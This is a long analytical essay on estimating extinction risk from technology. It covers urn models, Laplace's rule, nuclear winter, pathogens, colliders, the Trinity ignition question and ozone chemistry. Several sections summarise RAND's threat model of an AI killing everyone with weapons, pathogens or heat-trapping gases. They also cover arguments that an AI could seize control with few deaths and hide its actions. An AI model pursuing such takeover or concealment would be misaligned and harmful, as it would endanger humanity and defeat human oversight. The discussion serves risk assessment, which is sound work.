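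The same care is needed with any estimate that assumes the urn contains a black ball. In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) set out to quantify the global catastrophic risk from human ingenuity, starting from a version of Bostrom's urn with at least one black ball. They say such an assessment is needed if his hypothesis is correct. A risk figure based on this assumption has to be multiplied by the probability that the urn does contain a black ball, which the urn model does not provide.

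### Linked balls and deeper layers

All the calculations so far assume that any reordering of the same draws would have been equally probable. Real inventions don't fit this assumption, and Bostrom suggests several changes to his urn. Strings or elastic bands could join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn could be a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd of people competing for money, fame and citations could replace the single hand.

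Strings between balls reduce the number of independent tests. If balls come out in groups of ten that always share a color, 250 draws amount to 25 tests, and the next hundred draws amount to ten. Laplace's estimate of the chance of at least one black ball in those hundred draws barely changes, from 28.5% to 27.8%, because the numbers of past and future tests both fall tenfold. With Haldane's even odds, the chance rises about ninefold, from 0.1% to 1%. Thousands of dyes based on the same chemistry should not count as thousands of separate demonstrations that technology is harmless.

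The tube is a bigger problem for the survival argument, since dangerous balls may lie deeper than harmless ones. Suppose humanity had a 95% chance of surviving the last 250 years. If the danger per year is constant, the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is 2%. If it has doubled every 25 years and continues to, the chance is 54%. The safe record was equally probable in both cases, so it is no evidence about which is true. The doubling time is invented, and a defender of the argument may fairly ask for a reason to believe that danger grows. But the defender also needs a reason to believe that it doesn't, and can't get one from the total number of safe years.

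Tabarrok, who is generally optimistic about technology, makes a related point with an old philosophical example. A farmer has fed a turkey every day for 1,000 days, and the turkey trusts the farmer most on the day before Thanksgiving. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of a bad day at about 0.1%. The turkey could make a better estimate only if it understood what farms are for. Similarly, someone who understood what makes technologies dangerous could learn more about the next one than anyone could by counting the previous ones.

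Bostrom's last change gives the balls different textures, which offer a clue to their color before anyone draws them. If texture is a clue, a long run of smooth white balls is little evidence that a rough one will be white. The safety record of earlier inventions that felt equally rough would be much better evidence, and that record depends on how many past technologies were dangerous at all.

A ball also may not show its color as soon as it is drawn. A hidden physical danger might kill everyone in the first experiment, but a technology that gives states an incentive to attack might do no harm until a crisis decades later. Tabarrok observes that if a nuclear war ever killed billions, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, though nobody would have guessed it when it was discovered. Some of the 250 safe draws, especially the recent ones, are therefore only safe so far.

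### Inventions that protect against other inventions

Other departures from the simple urn favor the optimists. Advances in medicine have made many diseases less dangerous, so drawing a white ball can make some of the remaining balls less dangerous. This undermines the idea that continued invention must end in disaster. If each century carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk started at 10% but protective inventions halved it every century, humanity would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

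Tabarrok uses the urn to argue that fast progress in many fields can make people safer. He supposes that every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus. Drawing one ball at a time is safe only if the antidote comes first, but people who draw many at once may get both together, and drawing quickly shortens the wait for an antidote that comes later.

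Developing many technologies at once helps little unless they make up a large part of the urn. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes first half the time if people draw singly, and 45% of the time if they draw ten at a time. Drawing faster helps more, but only against dangers that build up while people wait for an antidote. If a technology is dangerous until its antidote arrives, halving the wait halves the exposure, but if the danger lies in the first experiment, any later antidote comes too late.

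A protective invention also has to reach the people who need it. An attacker might need to release a virus only once, while a vaccine would have to reach billions of people. Even if scientists discovered both on the same day, the virus could be ready for use long before the vaccine.

Bostrom would rather influence the order of the draws, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This requires people to judge a ball's color before drawing it. Tabarrok doubts that governments would do this well. He says a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would restrict companies that wanted to generate electricity but do much less to stop North Korea. He also argues that the worldwide surveillance Bostrom discusses as a protection against black balls could itself increase the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom presents the danger of black balls as one reason for such surveillance and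 does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

Antidotes make the survival record harder to interpret. A safe run might mean that black balls are rare, or that antidotes have usually come in time. Someone who prefers the second explanation still needs a reason to expect an antidote to AI in time.

### Searching dangerous ground

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, replaces the urn with a problem from machine learning. A gambler with a limited number of coins must choose between trying new slot machines and staying with one that pays fairly well. Researchers also describe this choice using a robot that searches a landscape for rewards. In Manheim's version, the robot represents civilization and the rewards are new technologies. Unlike the gambler, who can only lose money, the robot may fall into a trap that destroys it. A black ball in the urn corresponds to a fatal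 trap in the landscape, and slowing dangerous technologies corresponds to fencing off the ground where traps are most likely.

In this version, the strength of a clean record as evidence depends partly on where the robot has been. A robot that has crossed a wide variety of terrain has better evidence of safety than one that has circled its starting point for the same number of steps. The robot can also choose where to step next, whereas someone drawing blindly from an urn can only draw again or stop. Humanity's survival record is then most useful for judging new technologies that are similar to those people have already developed.

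The landscape also allows for a danger that the original urn does not. The robot may dig so much that the ground collapses, even without any traps. Manheim suggests that white and gray balls could pile up until civilization became too fragile to survive a shock. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from the neighbors when something failed. A modern farm may depend on navigation satellites, computer chips and distant servers that thousands of other farms also use. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their different suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down.

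The danger could grow as systems gain parts. If a system needs all its parts, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, a system with 100 parts has a 9.5% chance of failing that year, and one with 1,000 parts has a 63% chance. Real systems have backups, which make them safer than this, but they also have shared weak points, such as the pigment factory, which can make many of them fail together.

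If Manheim is right, a harmless invention could increase the danger even as Laplace's rule lowers the estimate of it, because in a fragile world the invention may become one more thing that everything else depends on. Manheim also argues that when failures are rare, people go on building larger and more tightly connected systems, so the eventual failure is worse. Although we would expect a long quiet period in a sturdy civilization, such a period would also allow a fragile one to develop.

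He states three conditions for the hypothesis, all of which must hold. New technology must keep making at least one critical system more efficient but less resilient, resources must stay scarce enough that people economize on backups, and some weaknesses must remain hard to find. Computer networks are already an exception, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. If food, transport and communications all developed in the same way, accumulating harmless inventions would not make civilization fragile.

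## How many past technologies could have killed everyone

The butterfly clip, a small hinged clasp for holding hair, would have been harmless whether the most dangerous technologies always kill their inventors or never do. Its safe history therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does that of nearly every other technology in Bostrom's urn. A count of 100 million patents without a catastrophe consists mostly of inventions like the clip, which provide no evidence about how deadly the most dangerous technologies are.

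The useful evidence comes from extinction-capable technologies, meaning those that had a real chance of killing everyone, depending on how their physics turned out or how people used them. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases and particle colliders.

The research institute RAND examined three of these routes in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to. Much of what they found about these tools would also apply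 if humans used them.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear war might kill everyone by blast, radiation or a change in the climate. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, rules out blast by comparing the area that warheads could destroy with the world's urban area. The world had 14,000 warheads when Ladish wrote. If each had a yield of one megaton, about ten times the likely average, and killed everyone within the 155 square kilometers where it would flatten most houses, together they would cover about 2.2 million square kilometers. Ladish puts the world's urban area at about 10 million square kilometers.

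The same warheads, exploded at ground level, could spread dangerous fallout much further, over 112 million square kilometers. Ladish compares this with a land area of 510 million, but that is the surface area of the whole planet. Land covers about 149 million, so the margin is much thinner than the comparison suggests. There are better reasons to expect survivors. Wind spreads fallout unevenly, and neutral countries in the southern hemisphere would get little of it. Attacks on cities would mostly use air bursts, which drop little lethal fallout nearby, and people in shelters could come out after several weeks.

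Nuclear winter is the most plausible of the three routes. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, Steven Starr describes up to 180 million tons of smoke and a decade or more without growing seasons. He expects most people to starve and calls the arsenals a "self-destruct mechanism for the human race". But he also says it is debatable whether anyone would survive, so his view on extinction is closer to Ladish's than their titles suggest. Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale war would kill everyone below 1%. He cites Luke Oman, who helped build one of the severe models of nuclear winter and guessed that the chance in that model's worst case was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

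Scientists also disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, and another team's prediction of less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the famine. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now. The committee left out fallout and did no modeling of its own, so its report can't settle whether anyone would survive.

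*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that if a disaster ended all farming at once, some countries might still be able to start feeding themselves on edible microbes and synthetic food before their stores ran out. Feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16% of its yearly natural gas production and $530 billion worth of factories. A neutral country might be able to build the factories it needed, though one that had just lost its cities could hardly do so.

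Vermeer's team similarly concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It is therefore doubtful that today's arsenals belong on the list. The case for leaving out the 70,000 warheads of the 1980s is weaker, since most of these calculations use the smaller number.

### Pathogens, gases and colliders

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic causing human extinction by itself. An engineered disease could be worse, but Vermeer points out that one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

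RAND judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, so someone would have to find and kill them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the researchers could not rule this out as an extinction risk, but could not determine whether it was a likely one.

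Estimates of biological risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, partly because cheaper biotechnology increases the number of people who might try to cause one. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, disputes that estimate. In the forecasting tournament behind *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both experts and skilled generalist forecasters thought biological threats less likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or AI. RAND, however, found pathogens a more plausible means of extinction than nuclear weapons. The two results can both be right, because the forecasters judged how likely an event was and RAND judged whether an attempt could succeed.

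Pathogens also show how a technology can be capable of causing human extinction without adding much to the survival record. Several states have run large biological weapons programs, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, tried to weaponize anthrax. But there is no evidence that anybody has made a disease like the ones RAND imagined. Humanity has had almost no exposure to such a disease, so our survival so far is little evidence that we would survive one.

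The evidence that ozone loss could have killed everyone is weaker. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that an exploding star could make Earth uninhabitable by stripping away ozone, so a large enough loss might be fatal. But the review does not list chlorofluorocarbons among the human causes of extinction. They belong in this section mainly because manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine, and bromine destroys ozone more effectively.

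Carbon dioxide is a similar case. RAND concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Ord also considers the direct risk very low. Others reply that researchers have hardly studied the worst cases. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, certain clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding another 8°C of warming, though its developers stress the uncertainties. People burning coal in 1800 did not know how sensitive the climate was to carbon dioxide, and Bostrom imagines a world in which it was several times more sensitive, so that people faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

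Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave no part of Earth habitable. The RAND report called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, though the researchers were unsure how AI would help bring it about. This may be the clearest case on the list, but it has received much less attention than nuclear war and, as with pathogens, nobody has tried it.

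Particle colliders are at the other extreme. A collision might in theory create a black hole (the fear behind the Hawaiian lawsuit), turn ordinary matter into "strange" matter, or set off a change in the vacuum of space. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the astronomer Martin Rees's view that present experiments carry no risk under the favored theories of physics but could under some alternatives. Published estimates of the risk from one American collider ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000, and critics disputed the reasoning behind them. The most reassuring evidence is itself a survival record, since cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies without visible disaster for far longer than colliders have existed. Bostrom thinks disaster is more likely to come from a hidden mistake in the safety analysis than from very bad luck. If there is no such mistake, surviving colliders is no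 more informative than surviving a harmless technology such as the butterfly clip.

### Objections to the RAND analysis

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

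A reader of the reply objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately asked about ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defense of the study, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from it. This report counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if people survive, and RAND's calculations about survivors don't bear on that. The Observatory's example also has a weakness. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so the example shows that control can be gained with few deaths, but not how an AI would get into the position of that army.

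RAND's report acknowledges that the danger could be greater than its separate assessments of each threat suggest. An attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the places a pathogen had missed. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several threats combined.

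### What three or five survivals can support

How many technologies count depends on how one reads "a real chance". On a generous reading, humanity has survived all five candidates. A narrower reading might exclude colliders and ozone, leaving three. On a strict reading the number may be zero, because nobody has tried to cause extinction with the technologies that most plausibly could.

If humanity has survived three technologies that could have killed everyone, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20% chance that the next such technology causes a catastrophe. If humanity has survived five, the chance is about 14%.

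Another way to measure the evidence needs no prior. It asks how high the danger per trial could be before a clean run became a surprise. Setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the danger *p* gives what statisticians call a 95% upper bound:

| Extinction-capable technologies survived | 95% upper bound on the danger of each |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |

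If every such technology had a 63% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still survive three of them one time in twenty. Three survivals therefore can't rule out any risk below 63% per technology at the usual standard of evidence, though this doesn't make 63% a likely figure. Lowering the bound to 3% would take about 100 survivals, and even the generous list has five.

With so few trials, most of the answer comes from the prior. One way to express a prior is as an imaginary earlier record. Laplace's rule works as though people had already seen two trials, one of which ended in catastrophe. Other imaginary records give these results:

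| Imaginary earlier record | Chance before any real trial | After 3 survivals | After 5 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe in 100 trials | 1% | 0.97% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 20% | 14% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 69% | 60% |

Surviving five such technologies lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk (last row) considerably and the optimist's (first row) very little, and the two estimates remain far apart.

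Haldane's prior, which here gives even odds that no extinction-capable technology ever kills everyone, leads to a more optimistic estimate. The chance that the next one kills everyone is 4% after three survivals and 2% after five. But this prior is hard to justify here, because a technology is counted only if it had a real chance of killing everyone, and that comes close to contradicting a law that none ever will.

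### Trials still running

The calculations so far treat each technology as one we have already survived, but nuclear weapons still exist and may yet kill everyone. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as a period that ends when people find an affordable protection or lose the ability to cause the harm. He adds that there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons, in which case the trial has no end date.

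Nuclear arsenals could also become more dangerous. A commenter on a forum copy of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* calculated that if the United States and China returned to 1950s levels of military spending as a share of their economies, and put half of it into nuclear forces, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. The total could reach millions of warheads in about a decade. In an all-out war, states might use them alongside engineered diseases and swarms of drones that hunted survivors in bunkers. Even so, someone replying in the same discussion put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well under 0.1%.

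Surviving a technology so far is weaker evidence of safety than surviving its whole period of danger. Suppose that a technology that will kill everyone is equally likely to do so at any time in its first 400 years. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old, so they are about a fifth of the way through that period. If a share *q* of extinction-capable technologies will eventually prove fatal, the chance of surviving one this far is 1 − *q*/5, rather than the 1 − *q* chance of surviving the full period. With five technologies at the same stage, Laplace's starting assumption puts the chance that the next one will eventually kill everyone at 41%, compared with 14% if we had survived the full period for all five. The 400-year figure is invented, and a shorter period would make the record stronger evidence of safety. But counting nuclear weapons as a full survival assumes that the danger is over.

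The first nuclear explosion, in 1945, settled whether such a blast would ignite the atmosphere, but other potentially dangerous technologies have yet to be tried. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in existing life. Nobody has made them, so they cannot be counted among the technologies humanity has survived. Some scientists fear that they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes them as still hypothetical, but according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

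### What the rarity of such technologies shows

A short list is also good news. If almost no inventions have been able to kill everyone, such inventions are rare, and a new one probably isn't among them. The chance that a new technology kills everyone has two factors:

chance of extinction = chance that it is extinction-capable × chance that it kills everyone if it is

Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 5,000 major technologies and that five were capable of causing extinction. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 6 in 5,002 chance of being capable, or about 0.12%. Five survivals give a 14% chance that a capable technology would cause extinction, so the overall risk is 0.017%. If none of the 5,000 was capable, the chance that the next one is capable falls to 0.02%, but the chance that a capable one would cause extinction rises to 50%, because there are no survivals to learn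 from. The overall risk is then 0.01%. Someone who knew only that AI was a major technology could therefore reasonably put the risk at one or two in 10,000, however the argument over nuclear winter turned out.

RAND identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. Today's systems fall short of this, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report said they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Vermeer, who began as a skeptic, thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

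A detailed argument that AI could kill everyone raises the first factor, the probability that AI is extinction-capable. The 5,000 technologies are weak evidence against such an argument because they include things like the butterfly clip, for which nobody made a comparable case. Among technologies for which specialists did make a detailed case, the share that were extinction-capable is far above 0.12%. For someone fully persuaded by the argument, the first factor is close to 1, so the risk is roughly equal to the second factor, the probability that an extinction-capable technology does kill everyone. That is 14% with five survivals and 50% with none. An optimist who removes nuclear weapons from the list of extinction-capable technologies therefore makes such technologies look rarer, but also loses one of the few cases in which humanity might be said to have survived one.

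The optimist's best reply is that detailed cases for extinction have often weakened when people checked them. Many people assumed that nuclear war would kill everyone, but most of those who have done the calculations now doubt it. That is a good reason not to give the argument about AI full credence. It is harder to say how far to discount it, because the nuclear question depended on fixed quantities, such as how much soot a burning city produces, whereas an AI that wanted people dead could change its methods when one failed. RAND found that extinction by any of the three routes it studied was implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. People have survived pathogens and industrial gases while nobody with the means was trying to cause extinction.

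## Lucky escapes in the history of technology

A technology can also cause a catastrophe by accident. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of theoretical physicists to Berkeley, California, to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the tradition that the group soon decided a bomb was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion makes light nuclei fuse. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, wondered whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, one bomb might burn up the whole atmosphere.

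### Igniting the atmosphere

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer got "quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb.

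Compton remembered a less settled conclusion. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that he and Oppenheimer thought more experiments were needed to rule out a runaway reaction. But when the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets that day on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

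A year later, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in LA-602, a classified report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it mainly when electrons take energy from the nuclei and radiate it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and a reaction could sustain itself only if this factor fell below 1.

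Since they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most favorable reaction allowed. Even under these assumptions, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling below 3 at around 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, and the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping radiation.

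The three physicists still saw a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wrote that the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable".

That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke write that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Bombs also heat the air to only a few million degrees, and fusion is very unlikely at that temperature. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting an ocean would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,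 as real seawater contains.

### Three in a million

A widely repeated story makes the Trinity test sound like a calculated gamble. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. When a physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes both Buck's account and Bethe's reply.

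The figure is doubtful for other reasons too. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's supposed remarks to Buck match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

The calculation in LA-602 also gives a safety factor, which is not a probability. Converting it to a probability requires judging how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious mistake was one in 1,000, and the chance that the air would burn if the calculation was seriously mistaken was one in 100. The overall chance would then be one in 100,000, or ten in a million. These inputs are invented, but they show that a figure as low as three in a million requires great confidence in the people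 doing the calculation.

Physicists in the 1940s both underestimated and overestimated how easily fusion would occur. Chadwick and colleagues describe how measurements that decade showed that deuterium fuses with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, about a hundred times more readily than with itself. This was a great surprise, and for a time Bethe did not believe the first results. But Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the physicists had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, which turned out to be very difficult.

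### Castle Bravo

The best-known error in a calculation of this kind came on March 1, 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. It yielded 15 megatons. The designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the usual explanation is false. According to that explanation, the designers knew that the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would produce tritium but did not realize that the lithium-7 would too. Scientists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how much tritium it produces rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield,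 and a separate check at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in the assumptions about how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

Bravo is more troubling than the usual story suggests, because seventy years later the laboratory that designed the bomb still could not explain an error of more than a factor of two. If the designers had only missed one reaction, as that story has it, later designers could have added it and trusted the corrected calculation.

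Bravo's yield forecast doesn't show that LA-602 could easily have been wrong by the same amount, because the forecast was a best estimate, whereas LA-602 made pessimistic assumptions on purpose. It is fairer to compare LA-602 with Bravo's safety limit, which held. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, write that the planners had asked the designers for the largest possible yield as well as the most likely one, and that the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, kept aircraft far enough away to allow for an even larger yield, which may have saved lives.

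At a briefing the night before the test, the planners concluded that fallout should not reach Rongelap, an inhabited atoll nearby. It arrived within hours, and about 665 islanders on several atolls received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have contaminated these atolls even if the yield had been close to the forecast. The planners had allowed for a bigger explosion than they expected, but that did not protect the islanders from a mistake about where the fallout would land.

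### Bromine instead of chlorine

The physicists asked in advance whether a bomb might ignite the air, but manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for about forty years before anyone recognized the danger to the ozone layer. In his Nobel lecture, the chemist Sherwood Rowland traced the discovery to James Lovelock, who had invented an extremely sensitive detector. Lovelock found that the atmosphere contained roughly as much of one CFC as factories had ever made. Hardly any of it had broken down, so Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina asked what would eventually happen to it.

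They worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom can then take part in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Over most of the world, most of the chlorine is in stable compounds that do not attack ozone, but over Antarctica, reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds release it. This is why the ozone hole appears there each spring.

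Bromine destroys ozone in a cycle similar to chlorine's, but its compounds break up much more easily in sunlight, so more of the bromine stays active, even without icy clouds to release it. Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 to 100 times as much ozone as chlorine.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995) that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. Chemists at the time would probably have lacked both the knowledge to identify the cause and the instruments to make the necessary measurements. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

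Chlorine was cheaper and far more abundant than bromine, so industry was always more likely to use it in the world's refrigerators. But its price had nothing to do with its effect on ozone, and the cheaper element happened to be the less destructive one. Even chlorine did damage that Crutzen and Lelieveld (2001), in *Human Impacts on Atmospheric Chemistry*, describe as major and unexpected. The damage was slow enough that people had time to discover the problem and agree to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs.

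### Easy nukes and false alarms

Bostrom asks what would have happened if, after Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it had turned out that anyone could make an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might try to ban nuclear physics, but they could not explain the ban without revealing the secret, and students would eventually work it out for themselves. Governments might then try to confiscate glass and batteries, while people destroyed one city after another for money, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

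One could object that nobody picked the laws of physics at random, and that Szilard could have ruled out this particular recipe because lightning has struck sand and metal ores for billions of years. If bombs were that easy to make, some of those strikes would have caused nuclear explosions.

A milder version of the example survives this objection. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium today is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. Two billion years ago the figure was almost 4%, because uranium-235 decays faster than the rest. If a civilization had developed on Earth then, it would have needed less than half as much enrichment work to make a bomb. Bombs would still have required a large industrial effort, but more states could have managed it.

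Luck also played a part in false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such. Another officer might have reported it as real, but others would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war that night.

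### Physical chance and uncertainty

The physical chance that the Trinity test would set the air on fire, meaning the share of repeated tests in which this would happen, was zero. But in July 1945 nobody had the measurements to show this. The physicists' uncertainty was a separate quantity, the probability that a reasonable person would have given to ignition on the evidence available.

Teller made much the same distinction three months after the test. He wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The physical properties of air were the same in both cases, so he must have meant that the earlier conclusions were more likely to be wrong. The Trinity test could not have ignited the air, but how lucky the physicists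 were depends on how strong their evidence for that was at the time.

The fear of ignition is therefore evidence about how people make decisions, not evidence that nuclear explosions came close to burning the atmosphere. In wartime, a group of very able scientists went ahead before anyone had done the experiments that two of its leaders had considered necessary. This is more useful for estimating the risk from AI than the physics of nitrogen, which has nothing to do with AI, because people may make decisions about AI in a similar way.

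Suppose a civilization faces a series of unrelated questions like Teller's. Each time, the best evidence gives a 1% chance that a new technology will destroy it, and each time it goes ahead. Suppose too that its estimates are accurate on average, so that one in every hundred such technologies really is fatal. The chance of a perfect survival record after *n* decisions is 0.99ⁿ:

| Decisions taken at 1% risk | Chance of a perfect survival record |
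|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

After ten such decisions, the civilization will probably still exist, and its scientists may later prove that each of the ten technologies was physically harmless. The eleventh decision will still carry a 1% risk.

A more careful civilization might never accept a risk above one in a million. It would almost certainly survive ten decisions, while the reckless one would have a 90% chance, so surviving all ten favors carefulness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. People who know only that they have survived can't tell which kind of civilization they live in.

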